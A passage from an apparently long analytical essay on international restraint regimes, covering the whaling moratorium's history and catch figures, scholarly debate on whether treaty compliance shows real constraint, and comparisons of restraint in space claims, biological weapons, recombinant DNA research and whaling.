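Norway's position is the simplest, because it objected in time and never withdrew the objection. Norwegian whalers killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban. Their catch under the objection was 157 in 1993 and peaked at 736 in 2014. The government has raised the quota every year, from 1,000 in 2023 to 1,641 in 2026, but Marine Connection, a British charity, reports that ten boats took only 428 whales in 2025. EIA says whalers have no economic reason to catch the rest. Norway has also stopped requiring electronic monitoring on whaling boats, which makes its figures harder to check.

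Iceland did not object to the moratorium, because its parliament decided by a single vote in 1983 to accept it. Icelandic whalers then killed a few hundred whales under scientific permits before stopping in 1989, and Iceland left the Commission in 1992. Ten years later it rejoined with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. The Commission readmitted it by one vote, and many members still dispute the reservation. If a country can leave and rejoin with an exemption, the ninety-day deadline for objections does very little to bind it.

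Iceland has hunted commercially under this reservation since 2006. Its catch has varied with the market, and most of its fin whale meat has gone to Japan. World Animal News' *Japan and Norway Resume Commercial Whaling As Iceland Cancels 2025 Season* (2025) reports that the only company with a licence to hunt fin whales stayed in port in 2025, citing losses and a shrinking Japanese market. Iceland is now considering its own moratorium, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026).

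Japan kept whaling under scientific permits for more than thirty years. Its Antarctic catch fell from 1,941 minke whales in the last commercial season to 273 in the first research season. It rose to 440 by the mid-1990s and to 866 whales in 2005–06, when a larger programme called JARPA II began. The researchers collected data on the whales' age, diet and health, and the meat went on sale.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, as both countries had agreed in advance to let the court decide such disputes. In March 2014 the judges ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, did not qualify for the research exemption. Parsons (2014), in *Wailing about whaling*, summarises the result as a finding that the programme was illegal, but the court's reasoning was narrower. It accepted that JARPA II involved some scientific research but found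 that its design was not reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had not properly justified its yearly target of about 850 minke whales or seriously considered methods that did not kill them, and it kept the same plan even when catches fell far short of the target. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales.

Japan obeyed the ruling and killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15. It then designed a new research programme with a smaller target and killed about 333 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. It also stopped accepting the court's authority over disputes about marine life, so nobody could easily bring a second case. The judgment probably saved several hundred whales a year.

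In 2018 Japan asked the IWC to allow commercial quotas for abundant species and lost the vote 41 to 27. Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

Japan's withdrawal was good for the whales, at least at first. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and no longer needed to send an expensive fleet there to support its claim to be doing research. Its total catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to about 290 in 2023. But in 2024 it launched a new factory ship and added fin whales to its list of targets, and Marine Connection reports that it had killed 24 of them partway through the 2026 season.

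### Fewer whales killed, more whales alive

The table below uses the IWC's list *Total catches since 1986* and, for 2023, IWC figures in Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. It excludes unconfirmed reports and counts each Antarctic season in the year it began.

| Year | Under objection or reservation, or illegal | Scientific permits | Subsistence hunting by members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
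| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 357 | 0 | 6,718 |
| 1989 | 0 | 415 | 299 | 0 | 714 |
| 2008 | 580 | 1,004 | 352 | 4 | 1,940 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | 307 | 3 | 1,556 |
| 2023 | 550 | 0 | 369 | 294 | 1,213 |

The total catch outside subsistence hunting fell by almost nine tenths in three years, while American pressure was strongest. It rose again as Norway resumed commercial hunting and Japan expanded its research whaling, but it has fallen by more than a third since 2008 and is now about an eighth of its 1986 level.

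Most of the fall in annual catches from 66,000 whales in 1961 came before the moratorium, because whalers ran out of large whales and the Commission finally tightened its quotas. The moratorium affected the smaller remaining industry, which depended heavily on minke whales.

The recovery of the whales also can't simply be credited to the moratorium. The humpbacks that migrate along Australia's east coast numbered perhaps 150 in the 1960s, and The Queenslander puts them at about 50,000 today, which implies growth of roughly 10 per cent a year for sixty years. But the Commission had already banned all hunting of southern humpbacks in 1963. Their recovery owes most to that ban and to the end of the Soviet fraud, which had made the ban largely ineffective. The same is true of blue whales, which the Commission had also protected in the 1960s.

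The moratorium protected the species that whalers were still allowed to hunt in 1982, and it stopped them from returning to the others as their numbers grew. According to the IWC's *Total catches*, nobody has caught a blue whale since the moratorium began. Clare Perry of EIA told Mongabay that it "literally saved the great whales from extinction" (Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026)), but other rules deserve some of the credit.

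Some whale populations have not recovered. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite an estimate of only 30 right whales in the eastern North Pacific, a population too small for any ban to restore quickly. Soviet whalers probably killed most of the whales there that had survived nineteenth-century hunting.

### A pause that did not end

The whaling countries' best argument is that the Commission broke its promise to reconsider. Its Scientific Committee spent years developing a new way to set quotas, the Revised Management Procedure. The procedure calculates a catch limit from population surveys and past catches, and sets a lower limit when the numbers are uncertain. If a population has fallen below 54 per cent of its original size, the limit is zero. The scientists tested the procedure in computer simulations of a century of whaling, deliberately feeding it bad data.

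The committee unanimously recommended the method. Its chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest when the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993. The Commission accepted the method the next year but refused to set quotas until members agreed on an inspection system. Talks on inspection collapsed in 2006. The north-east Atlantic has more than 100,000 minke whales, so the method would very probably have allowed some hunting there.

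*Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) argues that environmentalists "hijacked" the Commission, and that members then gave little weight to scientific advice because they were fighting over values. The treaty's wording favours this complaint. *On the Life and Death of Wildlife Treaties* (Wandesforde-Smith, 2015) notes that an agreement meant to save the whaling industry has come to support an "almost indefinite moratorium" on most whaling.

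Supporters of the ban had a good reason to insist on inspections. The Commission accepted the new method in the same year that Yablokov revealed the Soviet catches. The method uses past catches to work out how many whales there once were, so it cannot protect whales if crews lie about how many they kill. But Australia, Britain and several other members would oppose commercial whaling even with an honest inspector on every boat, because they think it cruel to kill such animals for profit. This is a respectable moral view, though it is not part of the convention they joined.

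The voting rules then kept the moratorium in place. Lifting it takes three quarters of the votes, the same share needed to impose it, so if all 89 members voted, 23 could block any change. If the 1982 amendment had been set to expire in 1990 unless members renewed it, the whaling countries could have ended the moratorium with just over a quarter of the votes.

The Commission's latest meeting, in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, showed how firmly this rule protects the status quo. Norway's delegate, Petter Meier, told the opening session that since 1982 the IWC had been an example of how not to run an international organisation. Antigua and Barbuda then proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. *International Whaling Commission rejects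 push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the text on the last day. In *IWC70*, the campaign group OceanCare attributes the withdrawal to massive opposition from other members.

The resolution could not have lifted the moratorium by itself, since that takes an amendment to the Schedule. Opponents of whaling could not pass their own amendment either, which would create the South Atlantic whale sanctuary they have wanted since the late 1990s. The proposal failed by one vote in 2024, according to Kämmerer (2026), in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, and by four votes in Hobart. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) adds that Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, sent no one to the meeting.

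### What counts as success?

The political scientist Ian Hurd calls international whaling regulation "a tremendous success" and, in the same paragraph, says the organisation responsible is in such crisis that it might not survive. Hurd's *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) explains this contradiction by separating the goal of killing fewer whales, which can be partly met, from the goal of having a rule that forbids commercial whaling, which either exists or does not.

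In 2010, after three years of talks, diplomats proposed that the whaling countries accept quotas well below their current catches, give up their objections and reservations, and agree to the South Atlantic sanctuary. In return, the other members would lift the moratorium. Hurd estimates that the deal might have cut the yearly kill from about 2,000 whales to fewer than 1,000. Activists on both sides attacked it, and the Commission's meeting in Agadir, Morocco, ended without agreement.

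Environmental groups had rejected a plan that would probably have saved whales, but Hurd thinks they understood their own interests correctly. They saw the plan as raising the legal limit from zero, and they valued a limit of zero for its own sake. Once commercial whaling was legal again, the argument would have been about how much to allow, and they had watched the Commission lose that argument for decades before 1982.

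Later events favored the opponents of the compromise. The moratorium still stands, and commercial and scientific whaling together killed about 840 whales in 2023, which is within the range promised under the compromise. The opponents could not have known that Japan would lose in court and then stop whaling in the Antarctic, or that demand for whale meat would be so low. In the meantime, whalers killed thousands of whales that the compromise might have spared.

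Hurd also rejects the idea that governments' use of loopholes proves the law had no effect. Japan went to great trouble to describe its hunt as research, and Norway has kept its objection in force for four decades. Governments that did not care about the rule would not have bothered. The loopholes did, however, move most of the remaining hunt beyond the Commission's control. Norway and Japan set their own quotas, and other countries can do little except complain.

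In 2024 Peter Bridgewater, a former chairman of the Commission, and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that it has finished its job and governments should dismantle it. Perry replies in *Is the International Whaling Commission a ‘zombie’ organisation that should be disbanded* that it is more relevant than ever, because fishing nets, ships and pollution now threaten whales too. Closing the Commission would also remove the body that keeps the moratorium in force, when several governments want the moratorium to end.

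The moratorium has reduced the killing of whales, though the market, the American government and earlier bans also contributed. It did not persuade the countries that most wanted to hunt, but it worked despite their refusal because whale populations can grow even when a few hundred whales are caught each year. It failed as a temporary measure meant to last until the science was ready. Scientists produced a method for setting quotas within about a decade, but by then most members no longer wanted any whaling.

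## Does compliance show that a rule restrained anyone?

Most members of the International Whaling Commission have kept the moratorium on commercial whaling, but most of them had no whaling industry to give up. States tend to accept rules they already mean to keep. A good record of compliance may therefore show that a rule restrained the states that accepted it, or only that it required little of them.

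*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares the problem to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy do not, comparing the two groups' health afterwards reveals little about whether it works. The countries that sign a treaty are usually those already inclined to comply, so the treaty can look more effective than it is. Researchers cannot assign countries to treaties at random, so they have to estimate what each signatory would have done without the treaty.

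### Shallow rules and deep ones

By the early 1990s a number of scholars had concluded that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and that enforcement therefore matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states may comply because they choose treaties that are easy to keep. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras whose rehearsals the board has cut by 75 per cent play no more wrong notes at concerts than others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

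A fair comparison has to allow for how hard each treaty is to keep. Downs and colleagues measure this by depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country would kill 1,000 whales next year without a treaty. The table uses invented numbers to compare two treaties it might join.

| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
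| Catch without a treaty | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Legal limit | 950 | 300 |
| Depth (reduction required) | 50 | 700 |
| Actual catch | 950 | 500 |
| Did the country comply? | Yes | No |
| Whales spared | 50 | 500 |

Anyone who counted only violations would prefer the shallow treaty, though it spares a tenth as many whales as the deep one. The method's weakness is that nobody can observe the top row, the catch without a treaty. If whales were getting scarce and the country would have caught only 600 anyway, the shallow treaty would have no depth and the deep one would have spared 100 whales. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating that catch from the situation when the treaty was signed, or from the trend before it, and admit that both estimates are crude.

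Their main claim is that deeper treaties need stronger punishments. They imagine two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each would gain still more by raising its own tariff while the other kept its word. If one country cheats, the other suspends the treaty for *k* rounds. Cheating does not pay as long as

G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δ^*k*)

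where G is the one-time gain from cheating, L is what the cheat loses in each round of suspension, and δ is the present value of a benefit that arrives one round later. With δ at 0.95, two rounds of suspension cost the cheat 1.85 times L, and permanent suspension costs 19 times L. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits a cheat would lose. In the model, two rounds are enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

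Several agreements fit this argument. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and governments violated it more than any other arms control agreement. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were a fifth larger than their governments had announced.

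Downs and colleagues also acknowledge counterexamples. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race made deep cuts and had no provisions for enforcement. They came as the Soviet political system was changing radically, so it is hard to say what the Soviet Union would have built without them. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they object that governments know much less about producing such changes than about punishing a breach.

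### Confusion, incapacity and delay

Part of the opposing school's case is theoretical rather than statistical. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, deny that anyone can measure how often states keep their treaties. Iraq, for instance, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that. They treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and give three reasons for it. Officials do not have time to keep recalculating the national interest, so they follow the rule unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it. Most governments also feel some obligation to keep their word. Finally, a treaty usually suits the states that sign it, because they spent years shaping it and could have refused to sign.

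Downs and colleagues would accept that last point but draw the opposite lesson. If treaties suit their signatories, compliance is expected and is little evidence of how states would treat a rule that went against their interests. The underlying disagreement between the two sides is about how often governments want rules that each of them would be tempted to break, since even a demanding rule needs no punishment if nobody gains by breaking it.

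Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to three sources other than bad faith:

- **Ambiguity.** Negotiators often leave a phrase vague because they cannot agree on anything clearer, and governments later read it in different ways.
- **Limited capacity.** Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covered. Most of the others were poor countries without the experts to collect the figures.
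- **Delay.** A government may need years to change how its factories or farms work, and will look like a violator in the meantime.

Punishment would do little about any of these. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, money and technical help, and enough openness that governments have to explain what they are doing. If a government's excuses fail one by one, it must conform or admit breaking the rule. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres further inland than its 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States allowed. After years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty remained in force throughout. The United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, so persuasion was not the only influence.

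Both sides cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as a success for their view. From 1954 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge with their ballast water, and captains widely ignored it. In 1978 governments began requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that an official can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Inspection and the threat of detention probably worked much better together than either would have alone.

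Ambiguity explains a good deal in the four cases, including the quarrels over lunar mining and the insulin team's use of an uncertified plasmid, but it cannot explain the two largest violations. The Soviet officials who ran the germ weapons programme and the whaling fleets knew the rules and had the means to obey them. Chayes and Chayes allow for a few flagrant violations that call for sanctions, but in 1993 they also wrote that members of the whaling convention "complied fully with the quotas". That error was easy to make before Yablokov exposed the false Soviet catch reports in 1994, and it shows that the reliability of a compliance record depends on how well it was verified.

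### Separating a treaty from the decision to join

Later researchers tried to measure how much of a treaty's apparent effect comes from the kind of state that joins. Von Stein studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions such as imports. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so much of the compliance began before countries were legally bound. Von Stein concludes that the promise itself had little power to constrain them.

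Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still bind them later, when complying has become inconvenient. A government might also remove restrictions because it plans to sign, so some of the improvement before signature may be an effect of the treaty. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and von Stein's method reduced this to 13. But when Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13. Most of the remaining difference between the two estimates came from other statistical choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction. The exchange suggests that signing has a real but uncertain effect, and shows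 how much such estimates depend on the model.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to the weapons cases. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. A country that never wanted the bomb and one that gave up its plans under pressure look the same in the data, and both have reason to claim they never wanted it.

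In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a member. At constant rates, the chances over a decade would be about 50 per cent and 11 per cent. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the method cannot fully capture ambitions that governments hide. The result offers little support for rules without enforcement, because this treaty has inspectors and some of its members have been willing to back it with sanctions or force.

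### What would the ablest defector have done?

Statistics of this kind need many countries and many years, and the four cases cover too few of either. A simpler test is to ask what the actor best able to break each rule would probably have done without it. The rule can have restrained that actor only if the actor had both the means and the desire to do what the rule forbade.

**Territory in space.** After 1969, the United States was the country most able to claim territory on the Moon. It could land people there but could not keep them there, so lack of means almost certainly explains why it never settled. It could have made a symbolic claim, but it had little motive to, because the State Department had already decided that claims would do more harm than good. The treaty may have been the deciding reason it made no such claim, though nobody can be confident of that.

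The United States gave up its biological weapons before the convention existed, so its compliance mostly reflects a lack of motive. It is also fairly certain that the convention did not stop the Soviet Union, which had both the means and the motive to build such weapons. Without the convention, it would probably have built similar weapons and hidden them less carefully. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which a convention without inspections or penalties held only where it required little.

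The convention's effect on other capable states is harder to judge. France abstained from the weapons for years before it joined, which suggests that it didn't need to be a member to do so. But the same international norm may have influenced both the convention and France's own ban. The convention probably discouraged some governments from starting programmes, but this is an educated guess.

**Recombinant DNA.** Paul Berg's compliance proves little, since he had already shelved his experiment. Scientists who had not chosen the rule provide better evidence, such as Roy Curtiss, who stopped work already under way, and the laboratories that had been requesting plasmids. Without the appeal, some of them would very probably have gone ahead in 1974. The appeal therefore restrained people who had the means and the motive, at least in open research, but only for about seven months.

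**Whaling.** Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union were already hunting whales, so they clearly had the means and the motive. Japan's Antarctic catch then fell by more than four fifths from one season to the next, and Norway suspended its commercial hunt. Minke whales were still plentiful, so scarcity cannot explain such sudden falls. It is harder to tell how much was due to the moratorium and how much to American pressure. Even Chayes and Chayes write that Japan gave way to a threat of trade sanctions after "fruitless exhortation". But the main American threat applied to countries that undermined the whaling convention, so without a rule to undermine, the United States would have had much less basis for sanctions.

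The moratorium's effect today is less certain. Norway's unfilled quotas suggest that weak demand now limits its hunt more than the moratorium does. If the moratorium ended, Japan might expand its catch somewhat, but probably not to 1980s levels.

Only two of the four rules clearly changed the behaviour of actors who were able and willing to do what the rules forbade. The pause on recombinant DNA research did so briefly, and the whaling moratorium did so with the support of a powerful country. None of the cases shows a rule restraining a determined and capable actor for decades without outside pressure.

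### Restraint that nobody remembers

The four cases are also a biased sample, because people tend to remember restraint that succeeded or failed in a striking way. Scientists still cite Asilomar as a model, and the Soviet germ programme became notorious after its own managers exposed it. A government that considers a weapon and quietly drops the idea leaves little to remember, and omitting such cases makes the record look worse than it was. Undetected cheating has the opposite effect, because the violator is counted among the states that complied.

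In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas tries to recover some of the forgotten cases by listing technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

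Such a list shows that states do not always build whatever might give them an advantage. Maas suspects that it is too short, because some decisions left no public record. He also warns that after sponsors abandon a project, people assume in hindsight that it could never have worked and that the sponsors would have gone ahead if they had thought it could.

A list of abandoned technologies cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Thirty successes would be much more impressive out of forty attempts than out of three thousand. The nuclear programmes are more useful because historians have also counted the ones that produced a bomb.

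The list also provides little evidence about rules. Many of the projects were cancelled because they cost too much, lost support within the bureaucracy or duplicated another weapon, and Maas attributes only a few cancellations to concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. In most cases, one government was also deciding about its own project. A government that cancels a nuclear-powered aircraft because it is expensive and dangerous shows restraint without having to trust a rival to do the same.

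## What made restraint hold or fail in the four cases?

A party that cares only about its own interests keeps a rule when it expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. The expected loss depends on whether others find out and what they can do about it, so the party complies when

G < d × L

Here G is the gain from breaking the rule over keeping it. The chance of timely discovery is d, where "timely" means that others can still do something useful about the breach. Proof that a military laboratory had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak took fifteen years, too late to help. L is the loss others can impose after discovery, allowing for how willing they are to impose it. All three are the party's own estimates, which may be wrong.

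Few people are quite so calculating. Officials may find germ warfare disgusting, and scientists may not want a name for endangering the public. If C stands for this moral or reputational cost to the party itself, the condition becomes

G < d × L + C

Violators can suffer from a bad conscience even if nobody finds out, but their reputation usually suffers only on discovery, so strictly the reputational part of C should also be multiplied by d.

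Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 100 from a breach, that others would have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it, and that they could then impose a loss of 400. The expected penalty is 80, so the breach is still worth 20 to the country. It would not be worth committing if the country's moral objection counted as a further loss of 30, or if the chance of discovery rose to 30 per cent. Because the expected penalty is the chance of discovery (d) multiplied by the loss (L), neither deters a breach without the other.

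### The cases side by side

The table compares the four cases on the factors that affect this condition. For recombinant DNA, it covers only the 1974–75 pause, not the NIH rules that followed.

| Factor | Territory in space | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA | Commercial whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Low so far | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Moderate, for a few months | High for a few countries in 1982, lower now |
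| Visibility | High for a formal claim, lower for gradual control | Very low | Fairly high in open research | High for ships, low for what crews record |
| Capable actors | Two for most of the period | Many states | Few laboratories | A few whaling countries |
| Clarity of the forbidden act | Clear for claims, disputed for mining | Depends on purpose | Clear | Clear, except for research whaling |
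| Outside pressure | Little | Little, except on Iraq | Little at first | Strong in the 1980s, weak since |
| Legal exits | Withdrawal | Withdrawal; defensive work allowed | None needed | Several, all used |
| Moral norm | Moderate | Strong | A professional duty of care | Strong in many countries, weak in whaling ones |
| Result | No formal claims | Most states abstained; one vast secret breach | Apparently universal compliance | Far fewer whales killed; three countries carried on |

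Restraint held best where parties had little temptation to break the rules. This is unsurprising, but it can help explain why two parties to the same rule behave differently. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but only the Soviet Union thought a large biological arsenal was worth the effort.

Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, argues that the strategist Thomas Schelling was generalising from the American position when he called biological weapons "ridiculous weapons" that nobody would want even if a rival had them. A contented state with nuclear weapons gains little from germs, but a state that wants to challenge a stronger enemy may gain a good deal, because biological weapons are cheap and suit surprise attacks. A 1969 UN study that Koblentz cites put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square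 kilometre at about $1 with biological weapons, $800 with nuclear and $2,000 with conventional, though nobody seems to know how its experts got those figures. In 1999 an American defence agency spent $1.6 million building a small plant that could have produced biological agents.

Restraint does not seem to depend mainly on how few parties could break the rule. In a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the military analyst Paul Scharre calls the number of countries that must take part a critical factor, and notes that arms control was easier when there were only two great powers. Biological weapons nearly reverse this pattern. Many countries could have afforded a programme and most abstained, while one of the two great powers was the worst offender. Having more capable parties makes it likelier that one is strongly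 tempted, but the number alone would have been a poor guide to whether restraint held here.

### Clear rules that are hard to check

Schelling thought that the limits most likely to hold are simple and not a matter of degree. A complete ban on gas is easy to understand because it leaves no questions about how much is allowed, where or against whom. Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, though fear of retaliation was probably a bigger reason than the simplicity of the rule. They also tried to spare each other's civilians from bombing, but that attempt had no such clear limit and failed.

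The whaling moratorium and the ban on territorial claims in space are both simple, total bans, and most disputes about them concern areas where the rule is less simple, such as research permits and lunar mines. The biological weapons ban is also total, but NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) treats the difficulty of proving intent as the ban's critical weakness. Soviet officials knew they were breaking the ban, but outsiders couldn't see the violation.

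A total ban can also make cheating more attractive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a secret weapon shifts the balance of power more when the state is supposed to have no others. Whaling doesn't have this problem because a poached whale gives the poacher no power over everyone else, though it may sell for more when they have stopped hunting.

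### Norms and the Soviet programme

Anyone who thinks norms explain restraint has to explain why the largest breach, the Soviet biological weapons programme, violated the strongest norm in the table.

A norm can work through the conscience of the people who would have to break it. But many Soviet officials believed the Americans were secretly cheating too, which must have made their own work easier to justify. A norm can also raise L, because the world will treat an exposed violator more harshly. But the Soviet government had reason to expect it could avoid exposure, so the expected penalty was small even if L was large.

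Koblentz suggests that the same norm worked better elsewhere because the outlaw status of biological weapons makes them unattractive to states that mainly want to defend what they have, as most states do. The norm probably stopped some governments that were only mildly interested in the weapons, but it was never likely to stop one that badly wanted them and could keep its program secret.

### Whaling in plain sight

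Commercial whaling continued after the 1986 moratorium even though discovery was practically certain. Japan and the Soviet Union openly reported their first Antarctic catches under the moratorium. Norway's government publishes its quotas, and the country has killed 17,000 minke whales since 1986, according to EIA. These countries' objections to the moratorium made the hunts lawful, and the Commission had no penalty to apply.

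Governments that catch a cheat often prefer to say little. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The institute is deeply sceptical of arms control, but the cases support it on this point. American officials avoided accusing the Soviet Union over its orbital missile, Norway kept quiet about Soviet whaling, and Britain and the United States raised Vladimir Pasechnik's revelations with Mikhail Gorbachev in private. In each case, a public accusation might have endangered something the accuser valued more than exposing the violation.

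Silence about a violation can also encourage others to commit one. According to one statement at a 2000 U.S. House hearing on the biological weapons convention, Iraq's unpunished use of chemical weapons against Iran persuaded other governments and terrorists that such weapons carried "little risk". This claim is hard to prove, but it follows from the condition, since a government estimates L partly from what happened to the last offender.

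### Penalties from outside

Some of the restraint described as voluntary was backed by penalties. According to Statista, Norway killed 752 minke whales in 1986–87 and then faced the threat of sanctions. It suspended its commercial hunt soon afterwards. The NIH could use its power over grants to enforce the laboratory rules that replaced the recombinant DNA pause. Iraq admitted to its biological weapons while under trade sanctions and compulsory inspection.

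Outsiders seem to have imposed penalties mainly when they had little to lose by doing so. Cutting Japan's fishing quota hurt nobody in the United States, whereas banning fish imports from an ally would have started a trade dispute. The NIH could withhold money from Martin Cline and spend it on somebody else. Western governments had much more to lose by punishing the Soviet Union for its germ programme, and they hardly tried.

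### Restraint by scientists

The Asilomar case suggests that groups other than states can restrain dangerous activities. Eleven biologists with no legal authority started a pause that laboratories in several countries observed before any government had made rules.

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke searched for efforts by private actors to control a risky technology and chose six to study closely. In one of them, the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 and 1940 to persuade colleagues to withhold research that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi took an important step when he reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement on carbon. The effort succeeded after the National Academy of Sciences, with help from journals, began to screen sensitive papers.

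Loke finds that self-restraint is more likely when the danger is easy to imagine, the field is small, and respected scientists and journals support it. These conditions supply the terms of the compliance condition without state enforcement. In a small field, colleagues are likely to notice a breach, and a journal that refuses a paper removes most of what the scientist hoped to gain from it. Loke also lists the threat of government regulation, but it seems to have contributed little to Szilard's campaign or the 1974 pause.

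Governments usually take over later, as the NIH did after Asilomar and the United States did when it wrote nuclear secrecy into law after the Second World War. But governments are not always stricter than the people they take over from. After companies that make synthetic DNA agreed to screen their customers and orders, the US government issued guidance that was weaker than either of the industry's own standards.

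Private restraint is therefore possible, but Loke calls such efforts rare, and his successful examples come from small communities. These examples don't show that scientists could maintain a restriction for decades against a government that wanted to break it.

### Why states resist inspection

Better inspection would have raised the chance of discovering the Soviet germ programme, and probably the Soviet whaling fraud too. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom accept enough inspection because it reveals more than whether they are complying. An inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspection must reveal enough to reassure the inspecting side, but not so much that this side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides will go on arming, even though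 a deal would leave both better off.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. The first will keep an agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Each round, a secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W − V is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ discounts the next round. On the left, S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and fighting, and the cheat can lose at most S. The other side detects an unsuccessful effort with probability τ. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state reveals new weapons as soon as it has them, to gain bargaining power, so a successful effort always comes to light. If λ is 10 per cent and τ is 20 per cent, the cheat loses its reward from the agreement with a probability of 0.1 +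 0.2 × 0.9, or 28 per cent.

Inspections raise τ, but they may also improve the inspecting side's chances of winning a war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, chiefly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

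The trade-off is milder when outsiders can watch from a distance. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and could be seen by spies during construction. Some countries exceeded the tonnage limits, but nobody could easily hide an extra battleship. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared they would discover how little war material it had.

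Well-designed monitoring can also help restraint hold. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

### Does the trade-off explain the biological weapons ban?

The convention fits this theory only in part. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban without inspections is viable only if each side's own intelligence is good enough to detect cheating, and that it must be better when the temptation to cheat is stronger. Intelligence on biological weapons was poor. Edward Lacey, a State Department official, told Congress in 2001 that the convention was "inherently difficult to verify" (USINFO 2001). American negotiators had accepted the ban anyway because they underestimated the Soviet temptation to cheat.

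This mistake cannot occur in the model, because the model assumes that each side knows how much the other would gain by cheating. The model also assumes that a state reveals its new weapons, which fits the Soviet programme badly, since the Soviet government kept its biological weapons secret even after it had them.

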